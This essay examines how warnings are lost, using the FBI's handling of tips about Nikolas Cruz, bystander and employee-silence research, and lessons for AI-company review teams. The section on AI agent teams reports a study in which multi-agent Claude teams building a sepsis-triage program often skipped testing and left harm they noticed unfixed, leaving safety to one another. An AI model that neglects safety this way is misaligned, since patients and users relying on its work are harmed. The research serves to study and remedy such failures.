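The procedure let a supervisor close a case based on a spoken summary, without hearing the call or writing down his reasons, so his decision could only be as good as the summary. If the operator told him about the rifle, the school and the YouTube comment, he made a terrible judgment, and the FBI needed better supervisors. If she told him that a family friend was worried about an angry teenager and had already called the police, most supervisors would have made the same decision, and replacing him would not fix the problem. A three-line note of his reasons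 would have shown which account she gave him.

Adding a supervisor also helps little if the supervisor sees only what the operator passes on, because an operator who underrates a threat will probably describe it in a way that makes the supervisor underrate it too.

The old lead should have made the January call more alarming. In September the FBI had a threat but had not identified its author, and the January caller named him and described his guns and the accounts he posted from. According to CNN, the FBI did not act on the match because nobody had labeled the earlier report a national security threat. The operator found a closed file and could easily have assumed that someone had investigated the case and found it harmless. If the agent in Jackson had recorded the reason for closing it as "author not identified, reopen if a name turns up", the operator would have known that the caller had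 supplied the missing name.

### What one more step could have done

Several small steps would very probably have kept one of the tips open. A request to Google could have identified the commenter more than four months before the attack. The supervisor could have listened to the recording in under 15 minutes. He or the operator could have called the police in Parkland and asked what they were doing about Cruz.

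Acting on the warnings might not have prevented the shooting. Bowdich told the House that even if the FBI had done everything right, he was not sure it could have arrested Cruz, who had no felony record and had bought his guns legally. The commission lists seven guns, including the rifle he used in the shooting, which he had owned for almost a year by the time of the call. Officers could have knocked on his door, asked to search the house and warned the school. Any of these might have stopped or delayed him, but Bowdich said he did not know whether they would have.

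The chairman of the House hearing said local police had gone to the Cruz home at least 39 times. In February 2016 a neighbor reported an Instagram post suggesting Cruz might shoot up the school, and a deputy passed this to the officer stationed there, with no known result. The commission counted at least 30 people who knew of troubling behavior before the attack and either didn't report it or reported it to someone who failed to act.

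There are also reasons to think a visit in January could have mattered. Cruz bought another rifle two weeks after the call. He may not have made up his mind by early January, since he recorded the videos announcing the attack only in the week before it, and that same week he searched online for a therapist for homicidal thoughts.

A visit can be justified even if it has only a small chance of preventing an attack. Suppose that one in a hundred people reported in calls like this goes on to kill 17 others, and that a visit from an agent prevents one such attack in ten. A thousand visits would then save 17 lives, or one for every 59 visits. If a typical attacker killed four people instead, saving one life would take 250 visits, which still seems a reasonable use of an agent's time. These numbers are invented, but a supervisor who asks whether he could arrest the man is using far too strict a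 test.

### Rebuilding the tip line

By the March hearings, FBI inspectors had made 16 recommendations and the bureau had acted on nine. It had doubled the number of agents supervising call-takers and put a supervisor on duty during quiet night hours that previously had none. Supervisors now had to review a call like the one about Cruz before anyone could close it. Staff who read electronic tips got a display that picked out words such as "bomb", "gun" and "school shooter".

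The FBI described further changes in a letter to the Florida commission that November. According to WLRN (2018), it promised additional staff who were qualified to analyze tips as well as take them. CNN reports that the additions included 12 supervising agents, and lists the main changes to the procedure:

- One tier of staff handles nuisance calls and general questions, and another takes calls that could produce a lead.
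- The second tier's written summaries get a score based on a list of threat words, and speech-to-text software helps to find those words in the transcripts.
- If the summary contains even one threat word, a supervising agent must review the call, although the operator saw no value in it.
- A quality team reviews every call about a threat to life or terrorism, and some others.

The word list is a trigger rule, so a call that contains a listed word must be escalated whatever the operator thinks. The January call would have triggered it several times. But that call reached a supervisor without any trigger, so the duty to review escalated calls properly is the more important change. If the rule is applied to the operator's summary, it will also miss any mention of a gun that the operator leaves out. The transcripts should help with that. The first tier is also a new place for a serious call to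 get stuck, if someone mistakes a frightened, rambling caller for a nuisance.

It is less clear how the FBI's dealings with local police changed. Bowdich said that when a threat was urgent but not a federal matter, a supervisor would often phone the local agency, which the FBI calls a warm transfer. That is hard to reconcile with the bureau's 136-page internal report. According to Inside Edition's summary, *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About Nikolas Cruz*, the tip line did not regularly share information with state or local bodies, and staff put speed ahead of quality when collecting information. CNN's list of changes includes training in how to relay threats to life, but no rule that someone must call the local police.

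The changes also sent field offices much more work. Bowdich said the number of leads had risen "tremendously" since the shooting and called this a bit of an overcorrection, though better than the opposite. He gave no figure, but if the share of tips that became leads had only doubled, to 4 percent, each of the 56 offices would have received about ten more leads a week.

### Whether the changes worked

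Nobody appears to have published an audit of whether the tip line now misses fewer threats. The Justice Department's inspector general has since examined related parts of the FBI's work, and the results are not encouraging.

DOJ OIG (2020) audited the FBI's assessments of possible homegrown extremists from 2012 to 2018. The audit drew on a 2017 internal review in which field offices found problems with their handling of 6 percent of potential terrorist threats over three years. Many of those cases then went more than a year without follow-up, according to the Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Cruz had mental health problems, and DOJ OIG said when it released the report that the FBI had no effective way to judge whether people with such problems posed a real threat. It also noted that field offices were receiving more tips.

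The 6 percent figure is the closest to a published error rate, but it dates from before Parkland and measures mistakes in cases that had already reached a field office. It doesn't cover the 98 percent of tips that never became leads, including the January call.

DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Tips* (2024) covers tips about sexual offenses against children. In one case, a registered sex offender allegedly abused a child for 15 months after the FBI first heard of the allegations, according to WGCU's *FBI is still mishandling child sex crimes even after Nassar case* (2024). The FBI acknowledged "significant compliance issues". Better screening at the call center cannot help a victim if the agent who receives the tip does not act on it.

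### The same job with only the text

Tip line staff and reviewers at an AI company both look for a few serious cases among many harmless ones. In January 2018, the FBI had a caller who knew Cruz, had seen his behavior herself and could answer questions. It could also check his criminal record and send an agent to his door. An AI company's reviewer has only the conversation and whatever the company knows about the account. The FBI closed the case despite its advantages, so more information and more power are not enough to prevent a miss.

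The operator in West Virginia seems to have made much the same mistake that OpenAI's reviewers may have made in the Tumbler Ridge case. She noticed that the caller hadn't named a school or date, and the reviewers were looking for credible and imminent planning. Bowdich wished she had focused on the behavior the caller described. Waiting for details makes even less sense for a reviewer who can't ask follow-up questions, because a dangerous user has no reason to volunteer them.

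A reviewer at an AI company has some advantages over the tip line operator. She reads what the user wrote, while the operator heard much of her information secondhand, once, with other callers waiting. The reviewer's manager can read the same messages in a few minutes and has no excuse for deciding from a summary. It isn't public whether OpenAI's managers read the Tumbler Ridge messages themselves. A company may also be able to identify the user from its account records, which the agent in Jackson couldn't do.

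Parkland is only one case, and people know about it because of how it ended, so it can show how a warning gets lost but not how often that happens. Nobody has counted how many equally alarming calls the tip line closed that month about people who never hurt anyone.

The Parkland case also shows what can happen to a referral after it leaves the company. A report to a general tip line may join a queue where, before Parkland, about one tip in fifty went any further. A report from a large AI company presumably gets more attention, and a direct police contact, like the one OpenAI has promised in Canada, should help. If the company sends the user's messages together with the chatbot's replies, the police can judge the threat for themselves. With only a short summary, they would have to depend on the reviewer, as the supervisor depended on his operator.

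## Experiments on diffusion of responsibility

The FBI supervisor who closed the January call about Nikolas Cruz may have thought the local police were already dealing with him. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies and recording who helps. They found that a witness to an emergency is less likely to help when other people are present, which they call the bystander effect. Whether a warning is safer with one reviewer than with twelve depends on how many of the twelve see the case and whether any one of them can act on it alone.

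### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 an attacker stabbed Kitty Genovese to death outside her home in New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 neighbors had watched and none had called the police. Later research has questioned that account, but the report led two psychologists to ask whether the number of witnesses could itself have been the reason no one called.

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané invited 72 New York University students to discuss the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to spare them embarrassment. The other voices were all recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet.

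Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask the others what they were doing, and the experimenter had said he would not be listening. To get help, the student had to leave the room and find an assistant at the end of the hall. The researchers timed how long this took and stopped after six minutes.

They varied how many other people the student believed were listening. The main comparison covers 52 women:

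| Other bystanders, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the man's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only witness eventually reported the seizure. Of the 13 who thought four others could also hear it, five (38 percent) never did. The groups were small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

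The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. Personality tests did not predict who would help. A company therefore probably can't detect this problem by asking its reviewers about it, or avoid it by hiring more caring people.

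Like a reviewer who escalates, the students only had to tell somebody. Darley and Latané distinguish this "reportorial" help from direct help, such as pulling a swimmer out of the water, which may take strength or training. In one version of the experiment, the other bystander said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. Students reported the seizure just as readily when they believed he was listening. This is slight evidence that having specialists nearby would not make a first reviewer less likely to escalate, but only five students took part in that version.

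### Divided responsibility, other people's calm and embarrassment

People hold back in groups for several reasons, and popular accounts often call all of them diffusion of responsibility. Strictly, the term applies only when a person recognizes the emergency but leaves it to others. People also hold back because they see nobody else reacting and conclude that nothing is wrong, or because they fear the embarrassment of raising the alarm in front of others about something harmless.

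Latané and Darley later described helping as five steps, which are listed in an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. A person has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know what to do and then do it. Other people's calm interferes with the second step. Diffusion of responsibility interferes with the third, so it affects only someone who has already recognized the emergency.

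These problems need different remedies. Suppose a reviewer rates a user's new messages as less dangerous because she saw that a colleague dismissed the earlier ones as fiction. Making her personally responsible for the case will not change what she believes about it, but hiding the colleague's verdict until she has recorded her own might. If she is instead afraid of looking foolish, how the team treats people who raise false alarms matters more.

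The intercom experiment comes close to isolating diffusion, because the students could not see how anyone else reacted and nobody was watching them. Even then, Darley and Latané suggest that there may be several causes: the students share the responsibility, they share the blame if things go badly, and each can assume that somebody has already gone for help. A case log that shows whether anyone has contacted the police would correct that last assumption, but it would not address the shared blame.

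### The size of the effect, and what danger does to it

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants, published between the 1960s and 2010. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, an effect of that size would cut the share to about 36 percent. The fall from 85 to 31 percent in the 1968 intercom experiment is roughly four times as large on the same scale, so anyone who plans a review team around those figures is likely to overestimate the problem.

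The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. According to the meta-analysis, this is because people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which alarms them and makes them more likely to help. Other bystanders can also support someone who is about to confront an attacker.

*The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) tested the role of danger by staging a scene in which a man became violent toward a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who sat with another person. When he was large and brutish, having another person present made almost no difference, with 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those in pairs going to help.

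Few of the conditions that weaken the effect apply to a reviewer at an AI company. The danger is ambiguous, the possible attacker isn't present, and she risks criticism rather than physical injury. But the effect was also weaker among people who were not strangers, and most reviewers presumably know their colleagues. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which of these factors would matter more in a review team.

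### One witness or five

The bystander effect means that each person is less willing to help when more people are present. But the chance that at least one of them helps, which is what matters to the person in danger, can still rise.

Suppose that a single witness to an accident would call an ambulance with probability 0.8. If there are five witnesses, each calls with probability only 0.3. The chance that a given witness does nothing is 0.7, and the chance that all five do nothing is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.17. So the chance that at least one of them calls is about 0.83, slightly better than with the single witness. In general, if each of *n* people acts with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is:

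1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The five witnesses do better than one as long as each is at least 28 percent likely to call.

Darley and Latané applied this formula to their own results. If five bystanders each have a 31 percent chance of reporting the seizure before the man's voice cuts out, he has an 84 percent chance of help by then, compared with 85 percent with one bystander. But he would have waited longer with five. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, about half of the lone bystanders had reported it, and nobody who believed there were four others had.

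Surveillance footage suggests that people in trouble on a busy street usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91 percent of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help the victim. Most bystanders did not intervene, though. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four stepped in. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10 percent.

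The footage does not contradict the bystander effect, because it can't show what the same people would have done alone. Philpot and colleagues also counted even mild gestures, such as an open hand toward the aggressor, as intervention. And a street fight is much easier to recognize than a threat in a chat.

The formula also assumes that the five witnesses decide independently, which is often untrue of reviewers in an office. Reviewers read the same words, under the same policy, after the same training, so if one mistakes a real plan for a short story, the rest probably will too. Suppose half of all serious cases look alarming, and each of five reviewers would escalate those with probability 0.55. The other half look like fiction, and the probability for those is 0.05. Each reviewer's average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one escalates falls from 83 percent to 60 percent, well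 below the 80 percent for the single witness.

It also matters whether the bystanders can see each other. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed a 1981 review of more than 50 bystander studies. Each person was less likely to help in a group whether or not the bystanders could see or talk to each other. But the chance that anyone at all would help behaved differently:

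| Number of bystanders | Someone helped, bystanders kept apart | Someone helped, real groups in contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 51% |
| 3 | 91% | 49% |
| 5 | 93% | 58% |

Larger groups of bystanders gave more help when they were apart, but group size made no clear difference when they could watch each other. Stalder argues that diffusion of responsibility alone is usually too weak to cancel out the advantage of numbers, but people who are together can also copy each other's inaction and worry about how they look.

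The separated groups contained one real person and some imaginary ones, as in the intercom experiment, so their percentages are calculated with the formula above and depend on its assumption of independence. Stalder found the same pattern in two studies of online requests for help that used real groups, which is reassuring. The two kinds of study may also differ in other ways that affect helping.

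### When everyone at work already knows

Most workplace problems are less dramatic than a medical emergency, and the person who notices one usually has to tell a manager. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The voice bystander effect* that employees are less likely to speak up about a problem if they think their colleagues also know about it. They tested this in three studies, summarized by Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school.

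The first study was a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. Employees were less willing to raise problems they saw as open secrets. A survey like this can't show that shared knowledge caused the silence. Employees may have stayed quiet because they assumed their manager had already heard about a problem everyone knew about. The other two studies were experiments, and both showed the same pattern. In one, 163 undergraduates worked in a small laboratory hierarchy, and in the other, 440 working adults responded to a scenario.

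In all three studies, the result held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good, the two usual explanations for organizational silence. So even if a company reassured its staff on both points, a problem that ten people know about could still go unreported to management.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's peers get on well with the manager, because the employee can then easily leave the matter to someone the manager listens to. On a review team, that could be a senior investigator who talks to the head of the department every day. A junior reviewer might assume the investigator will bring up a worrying account, even though the investigator has barely looked at it.

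Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot* reports that two of the researchers also warn about rumor mills. As a problem becomes common knowledge among frontline employees, each becomes less willing to take it to top management. If a reviewer posts an alarming conversation in a busy team chat, she and everyone who reads the post may feel that the problem has been raised.

These studies measured whether individuals were willing to speak. As with the street fights, a manager may still hear about a problem if enough people know of it, even though each person is less inclined to mention it. But managers are usually harder to reach than an assistant in the hall, and once a few people have said nothing, the rest can take their silence as a sign that the problem is minor.

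### Teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents can have a version of the same problem, with each agent leaving safety to the others. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps. The problem matters if a company has several agents sort flagged conversations or write the software that flags them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for diffusion of responsibility in five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money. A company that sets a threshold for referrals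 faces a similar choice.

In each run, either one agent did the whole job or a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was about 35 points lower with two other models, and at most 5 points lower with the remaining two.

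To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, and whether any had noticed that the program was missing sick patients. If an agent had noticed, the model recorded whether it tried to fix the problem, said another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or did none of these. The model had to support each finding with a quotation.

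With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Teams should have had an advantage in testing because any of their nine agents could have done it, but the extra agents did not make up for the reluctance of each one.

Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. This suggests diffusion explains most of the gap, but it's weaker evidence than the comparison between teams and single agents, because the researchers assigned the type of team at random but only observed how the agents behaved.

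They then tried two ways to close the gap. In some runs, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In others, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
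| Written safety requirements | 15 points | 6% |
| Named safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Both | 32 points | 62% |

The lead seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to test and repair the program, while the written requirements made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the job. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught rose by 79 percentage points when there was a lead. With the oldest model the lead made no difference, but that model's team had already done almost as well as a single agent.

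Several more obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers told each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which apparently changed little. They also required coders to take any safety concern to the manager and had agents review each other's work. Many companies would try these measures first, and the reporting requirement is close to the ordinary instruction to escalate anything that worries you.

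In this task, however, a program that catches more sepsis cases also tends to treat more patients who don't have sepsis. Having a safety lead was therefore similar to lowering a review team's threshold for police referrals. That may be what a team needs if it has drifted toward saving money, but the experiment doesn't show that a lead makes the team better at telling which patients have sepsis.

The results were also weaker in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Naming a lead had almost no effect on its own. Combining a lead with written requirements raised the safety score by 8.5 points, while the advantage for single agents was 12 points. Diffusion explained little of the difference. One possible reason is that agents in ordinary teams noticed the misinformation in only about 7 percent of runs, whereas they noticed missed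 sepsis cases in 27 percent. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the oldest of the five models, an independent ethics lead raised teams' ethics scores above a single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a bystander effect in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, based on 22,500 interactions. In its experiments, models could either work out an answer themselves or go along with a group. Going along with the group in this setting is closer to taking other people's calm as a sign of safety than to diffusion of responsibility.

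The sepsis result is not direct evidence about people. An agent that sticks to its own module may be following instructions, which is usually what its developer wants. Human reviewers also respond to blame, pride and, in banks, personal legal responsibility. Still, the sepsis result and the intercom experiment both suggest that someone is more likely to act when it is clear that nobody else will.

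### A shared queue and a room of twelve

When a fight breaks out in the street, everyone there can see it and anyone can step in, but a review queue usually gives each case to one person. If she closes a case because she assumes the investigators would catch anything serious, the investigators never see it. Suppose each reviewer would escalate 80 percent of serious cases if she thought of herself as the last line of defense, but the bystander effect lowers that to 60 percent when she thinks of herself as one of many. The team then catches 60 percent at this stage, whether it has five reviewers or fifty, because no other reviewer sees the cases she closes.

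A queue from which reviewers choose their own cases should fail differently, through delay. Each reviewer could leave a long, unpleasant conversation for someone else. Somebody will probably take it eventually, as somebody probably would have in the intercom experiment, but the wait could be serious if the user plans to act that night.

The easiest remedy for either problem is to assign each case to a named reviewer and tell her, truthfully, that nobody else will read it if she closes it. This should produce more internal escalations, including some unnecessary ones, but those take up only staff time.

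When twelve people discuss a case, they all know about it, so the chance that somebody speaks up is fairly good. If each is 10 percent likely to object to a dismissal, and they decide independently, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one objects. But they can also watch each other and the managers for signs of calm, so their decisions may not be independent. Stalder's figures are no reason to expect twelve people in a meeting to do better than one careful reader.

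At OpenAI, managers heard a warning from some of the dozen or so employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, but the bystander effect could have hidden how many others agreed. Suppose eight of the twelve wanted to call the police and each was 40 percent likely to argue for it. The managers would hear from about three people and could easily conclude that the other nine saw no need to call. Asking all twelve for a written opinion before the discussion would have avoided that mistake. Nothing public indicates whether OpenAI did so.

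These predictions go well beyond what the experiments tested. The staged seizure was always meant to look real, so reporting it was always the right thing to do. The experiment therefore can't show whether making people more willing to act also makes them raise more false alarms, which matters a great deal when only one in a thousand flagged accounts belongs to somebody dangerous. The students also faced a single emergency, while a reviewer sees a steady stream of false alarms.

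Reviewers may be less prone to diffusion because they have a job to do, whereas the students had no particular duty to the man on the intercom. Of the studies Stalder reanalyzed, the one in which groups had the largest advantage over people alone used members of social-service groups, who presumably expected themselves to help. But the FBI supervisor who closed the case also had a duty to act.

No published experiment appears to have tested diffusion of responsibility among professional reviewers of flagged conversations. A company could do so fairly easily by mixing test cases into the queue, telling a random half of its reviewers that they alone are responsible for each case they receive, and comparing how many dangerous and harmless users each half escalates.

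## Why employees keep concerns to themselves

A reviewer who is the only person assigned to a case may know that nobody else will act on it and still keep her concerns to herself, because she expects trouble for raising it or expects her manager to turn it down. Management researchers call speaking up "voice" and withholding a concern "silence", so a reviewer who sees nothing wrong is not silent in this sense.

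Most of this research concerns criticism and suggestions that employees could withhold without neglecting their jobs, but escalating a dangerous user is part of a reviewer's job. The findings therefore probably apply little to explicit threats, and more to cases that fall outside the written criteria or that a manager has already dismissed.

### How silence spreads

In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, of New York University, argued that silence is often a trait of whole organizations, not just of timid individuals. *Sounds of Silence* summarizes their theory, which starts with senior managers. Managers dislike bad news, especially from subordinates, because it makes them feel threatened or incompetent. Many also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy.

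Such managers keep decisions at the top and give employees few ways to reach them. They rarely ask for criticism, and when they get it they show annoyance or attribute it to self-interest. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The managers then hear no objections and assume that employees agree.

Employees may be wrong to believe that speaking up is punished. For example, someone might object to a plan and then miss a promotion for an unrelated reason, and colleagues might connect the two. Morrison and Milliken expect shared beliefs to form most easily in stable groups of similar people who depend on each other's work, which could well describe a small investigations team. The three former OpenAI employees say the company fired them for being outspoken about safety. Even if OpenAI is right that they mishandled sensitive information, their old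 colleagues could conclude that raising safety concerns is risky.

The theory fits only part of a review team's work. A reviewer who warns a manager about a user is delivering bad news, but isn't criticizing the manager. It is much more threatening to tell the manager that his criteria miss dangerous people, or that he was wrong to close a case last week. So a team could escalate individual cases freely and never tell anyone that the threshold is wrong.

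Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers as evidence that silence is common. Only 29 percent of the first-level supervisors surveyed thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey doesn't test whether managers' fears and beliefs cause the silence.

### Forty interviews

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

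The interviewees most often kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's poor performance (15 people), problems with how the organization worked (14) and pay (11). Nine had kept quiet about disagreeing with a policy or decision, which is the kind of concern a reviewer would have if she thought her manager had wrongly closed a case.

They had several kinds of consequences in mind, and many gave more than one:

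| What they expected if they spoke up | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| A bad label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 11 |
| No effect | 10 |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Harm to somebody else | 8 |

The count in each row differs from the next by only one person, so the order means nothing. But retaliation was clearly only one of several worries, and a company that promises not to punish anyone, and keeps that promise, addresses only that one. A reviewer whose job is safe can still become known as the person who brings weak cases to every meeting. Milliken and colleagues suggest that such a label reinforces itself, because colleagues stop trusting and including the person, which makes her worse at her job.

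Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 thought colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own experience, and others from seeing what happened to somebody else.

The 85 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because the question was whether people had ever been in this position in their current organization. Most people who stay in a job for four years, the average among those interviewed, will have kept some concern to themselves. The interviews can't show what share of serious problems never reached a manager.

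### Five unspoken rules

Employees sometimes stay silent without weighing the consequences. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue that employees follow unquestioned rules about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The researchers drew these rules from interviews at a large corporation and developed survey measures for five of them. The measures helped predict silence even after accounting for other known causes.

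Suppose that a user has complained to a chatbot for two weeks about the boss who fired him. He asks when the staff parking lot empties, then says he is writing a screenplay. A reviewer thinks there is a 3 percent chance that he is dangerous. Each rule gives her a reason to let the case go:

| Unspoken rule | What a reviewer who follows it might do |
|---|---|
| Have solid data or a solution before you speak | Wait for a weapon or a date, which the user may never mention |
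| People take offense when you question a process they built | Avoid saying that the criteria miss users like this one, because her manager wrote them |
| Don't embarrass the boss in public | Keep quiet in the meeting where he calls it fiction, and tell him privately after he has closed the case |
| Don't show up the boss in front of his superiors | Leave the head of department with the impression that everyone agreed |
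| Speaking up hurts your career | Save her objections for cases she is sure about |

For reviewers, the demand for solid data is probably the most harmful of the five. If the threshold is 1 percent, a reviewer who sees a 3 percent chance of danger has enough to justify calling the police, let alone asking a colleague. But she has no proof, because a case with proof would not be ambiguous. Someone who wants to redesign the expenses system should do some research before bringing it up, but a reviewer often has no way to find out more.

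Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn these rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Employers could do little about rules learned only in this way. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and found that teammates held similar beliefs, with about 23 percent of the variation lying between teams. Teams that saw their manager as open believed in the rules less strongly. Open managers may weaken these beliefs, or people who hold them may see their managers as less approachable.

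What people report about themselves may also differ from what they do. In Starbuck's (2016) dissertation, *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, which used data from 1,032 employees, most of the unspoken rules predicted how much employees said they spoke up, but only one predicted how much supervisors said those employees spoke up. Supervisors' reports are imperfect, since some supervisors may not notice objections they would rather not hear. Still, much of the evidence on silence compares a person's questionnaire answers with each other, so it may exaggerate how much these beliefs affect behavior.

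### Raising more and withholding less

Over a year, a reviewer can raise many concerns and still withhold many others. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people spoke up and how much they held back. If the two were opposites, the correlation would be close to −1.

Suppose two reviewers each escalate ten cases in a month. One was worried about 12 users and did not report two of them, while the other was worried about 30 and did not report 20. A company that only counts escalations would consider them equally forthcoming.

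Sherf and colleagues also found that voice depends more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, while silence depends more on psychological safety, the belief that speaking up won't bring punishment or humiliation. According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the variation in voice that the analysis explained, and safety for 28 percent. For silence, safety accounted for 85 percent and impact for 11 percent. A survey that followed employees for six months showed the same pattern, as did a separate meta-analysis, *When Is Silence Golden*.

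Silence and voice can have separate causes only if the number of concerns a reviewer has can change. If that number were fixed, every concern she stopped withholding would be one more she raised, so anything that reduced silence would increase voice. A reviewer who expects her managers to act has a reason to read a long conversation closely and think about what it means, while one who expects nothing to happen may stop looking and so have no concerns to withhold. This interpretation goes beyond what Sherf and colleagues measured, but if it is right, a company could make its reviewers feel entirely safe and still get few escalations.

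### Learning the expected answer

A reviewer who does weigh up whether to argue with her manager has to compare what she might achieve with what it will cost her. Call the chance of changing his mind *q*, the value of doing so B and the personal cost of the argument C. Arguing is worthwhile when:

*q* > C / B

Fear increases *C*, the unpleasantness an employee expects from arguing, and futility lowers *q*, her chance of changing the decision. If she rates the benefit of a changed decision at 100 and the unpleasantness of arguing at 4, she will speak up when her chance of success is above 4 percent. If her manager gives way once in a hundred times, she will stay quiet, even if the company makes arguing half as unpleasant.

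Fear and a sense of futility often go together. Knoll and colleagues measured silence from each motive and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two within teams. When they compared team averages, teams with more open managers had less silence of both kinds, but the association was stronger for futility (−0.78) than for fear (−0.53).

Doctors who suspect child abuse are more like reviewers than most office workers are, because American law requires them to report it. In *From Suspicion of Physical Abuse to Reporting* (Flaherty, 2008), 434 clinicians recorded details of about 15,000 visits by injured children. They had some suspicion of abuse in 1,683 cases and reported 95 of them. They did not report 27 percent of the injuries they thought were likely or very likely due to abuse, even though they knew they had a duty to report and were taking part in a study of whether they did.

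According to the Canadian Child Welfare Research Portal's *Primary care physicians often fail to report injuries*, the researchers speculated that experience had taught these clinicians to report only the cases they expected the child welfare agency to act on, which tend to be the severe ones. In follow-up interviews with 75 clinicians, described by Psychiatric News, people said they applied lessons from earlier cases. A child with frequent minor injuries could be missed because each injury looks too small to report. But clinicians who didn't report despite strong suspicions often mentioned how well they knew the family, which suggests another explanation. That explanation wouldn't apply to an AI company's reviewers, who don't know the user.

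*Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) tested learned futility directly. In the first of two experiments, 339 university students suggested improvements to four aspects of student life. After each topic, about a third of the students were told that the researchers had kept their ideas, others were told that their ideas had been rejected, and a control group got no verdict. The verdicts were random. All the students could then choose whether to comment on another topic. Those whose ideas had been rejected every time were less likely to comment and felt more helpless. The second experiment, which brought the total to 654 people, gave similar results.

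The effect in the first experiment was modest, and the students had little at stake. They could also decline to comment, whereas a reviewer has to enter a decision on every case. If she has learned that managers reject escalations of anything that resembles a screenplay, she marks it as fiction. She escalates fewer cases, although nobody has silenced her and she may not feel silenced. Nobody appears to have measured this among trust and safety reviewers.

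The managers might even think things were improving. Suppose a team sends managers 100 cases a month and they approve ten for referral. The reviewers learn which kinds of cases managers reject and start sending only 30, of which managers approve eight. The approval rate rises from 10 to 27 percent, and the managers have less to read. But they no longer see two cases they would have approved, or any cases they used to reject by mistake and might later have reconsidered.

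Some of this learning is desirable. If managers judge danger well, a reviewer who adjusts to their decisions gets better at her job. But when a manager refuses to escalate, she learns only what he decided and hardly ever whether the user was dangerous, so she will learn from his mistaken judgments as readily as from his good ones.

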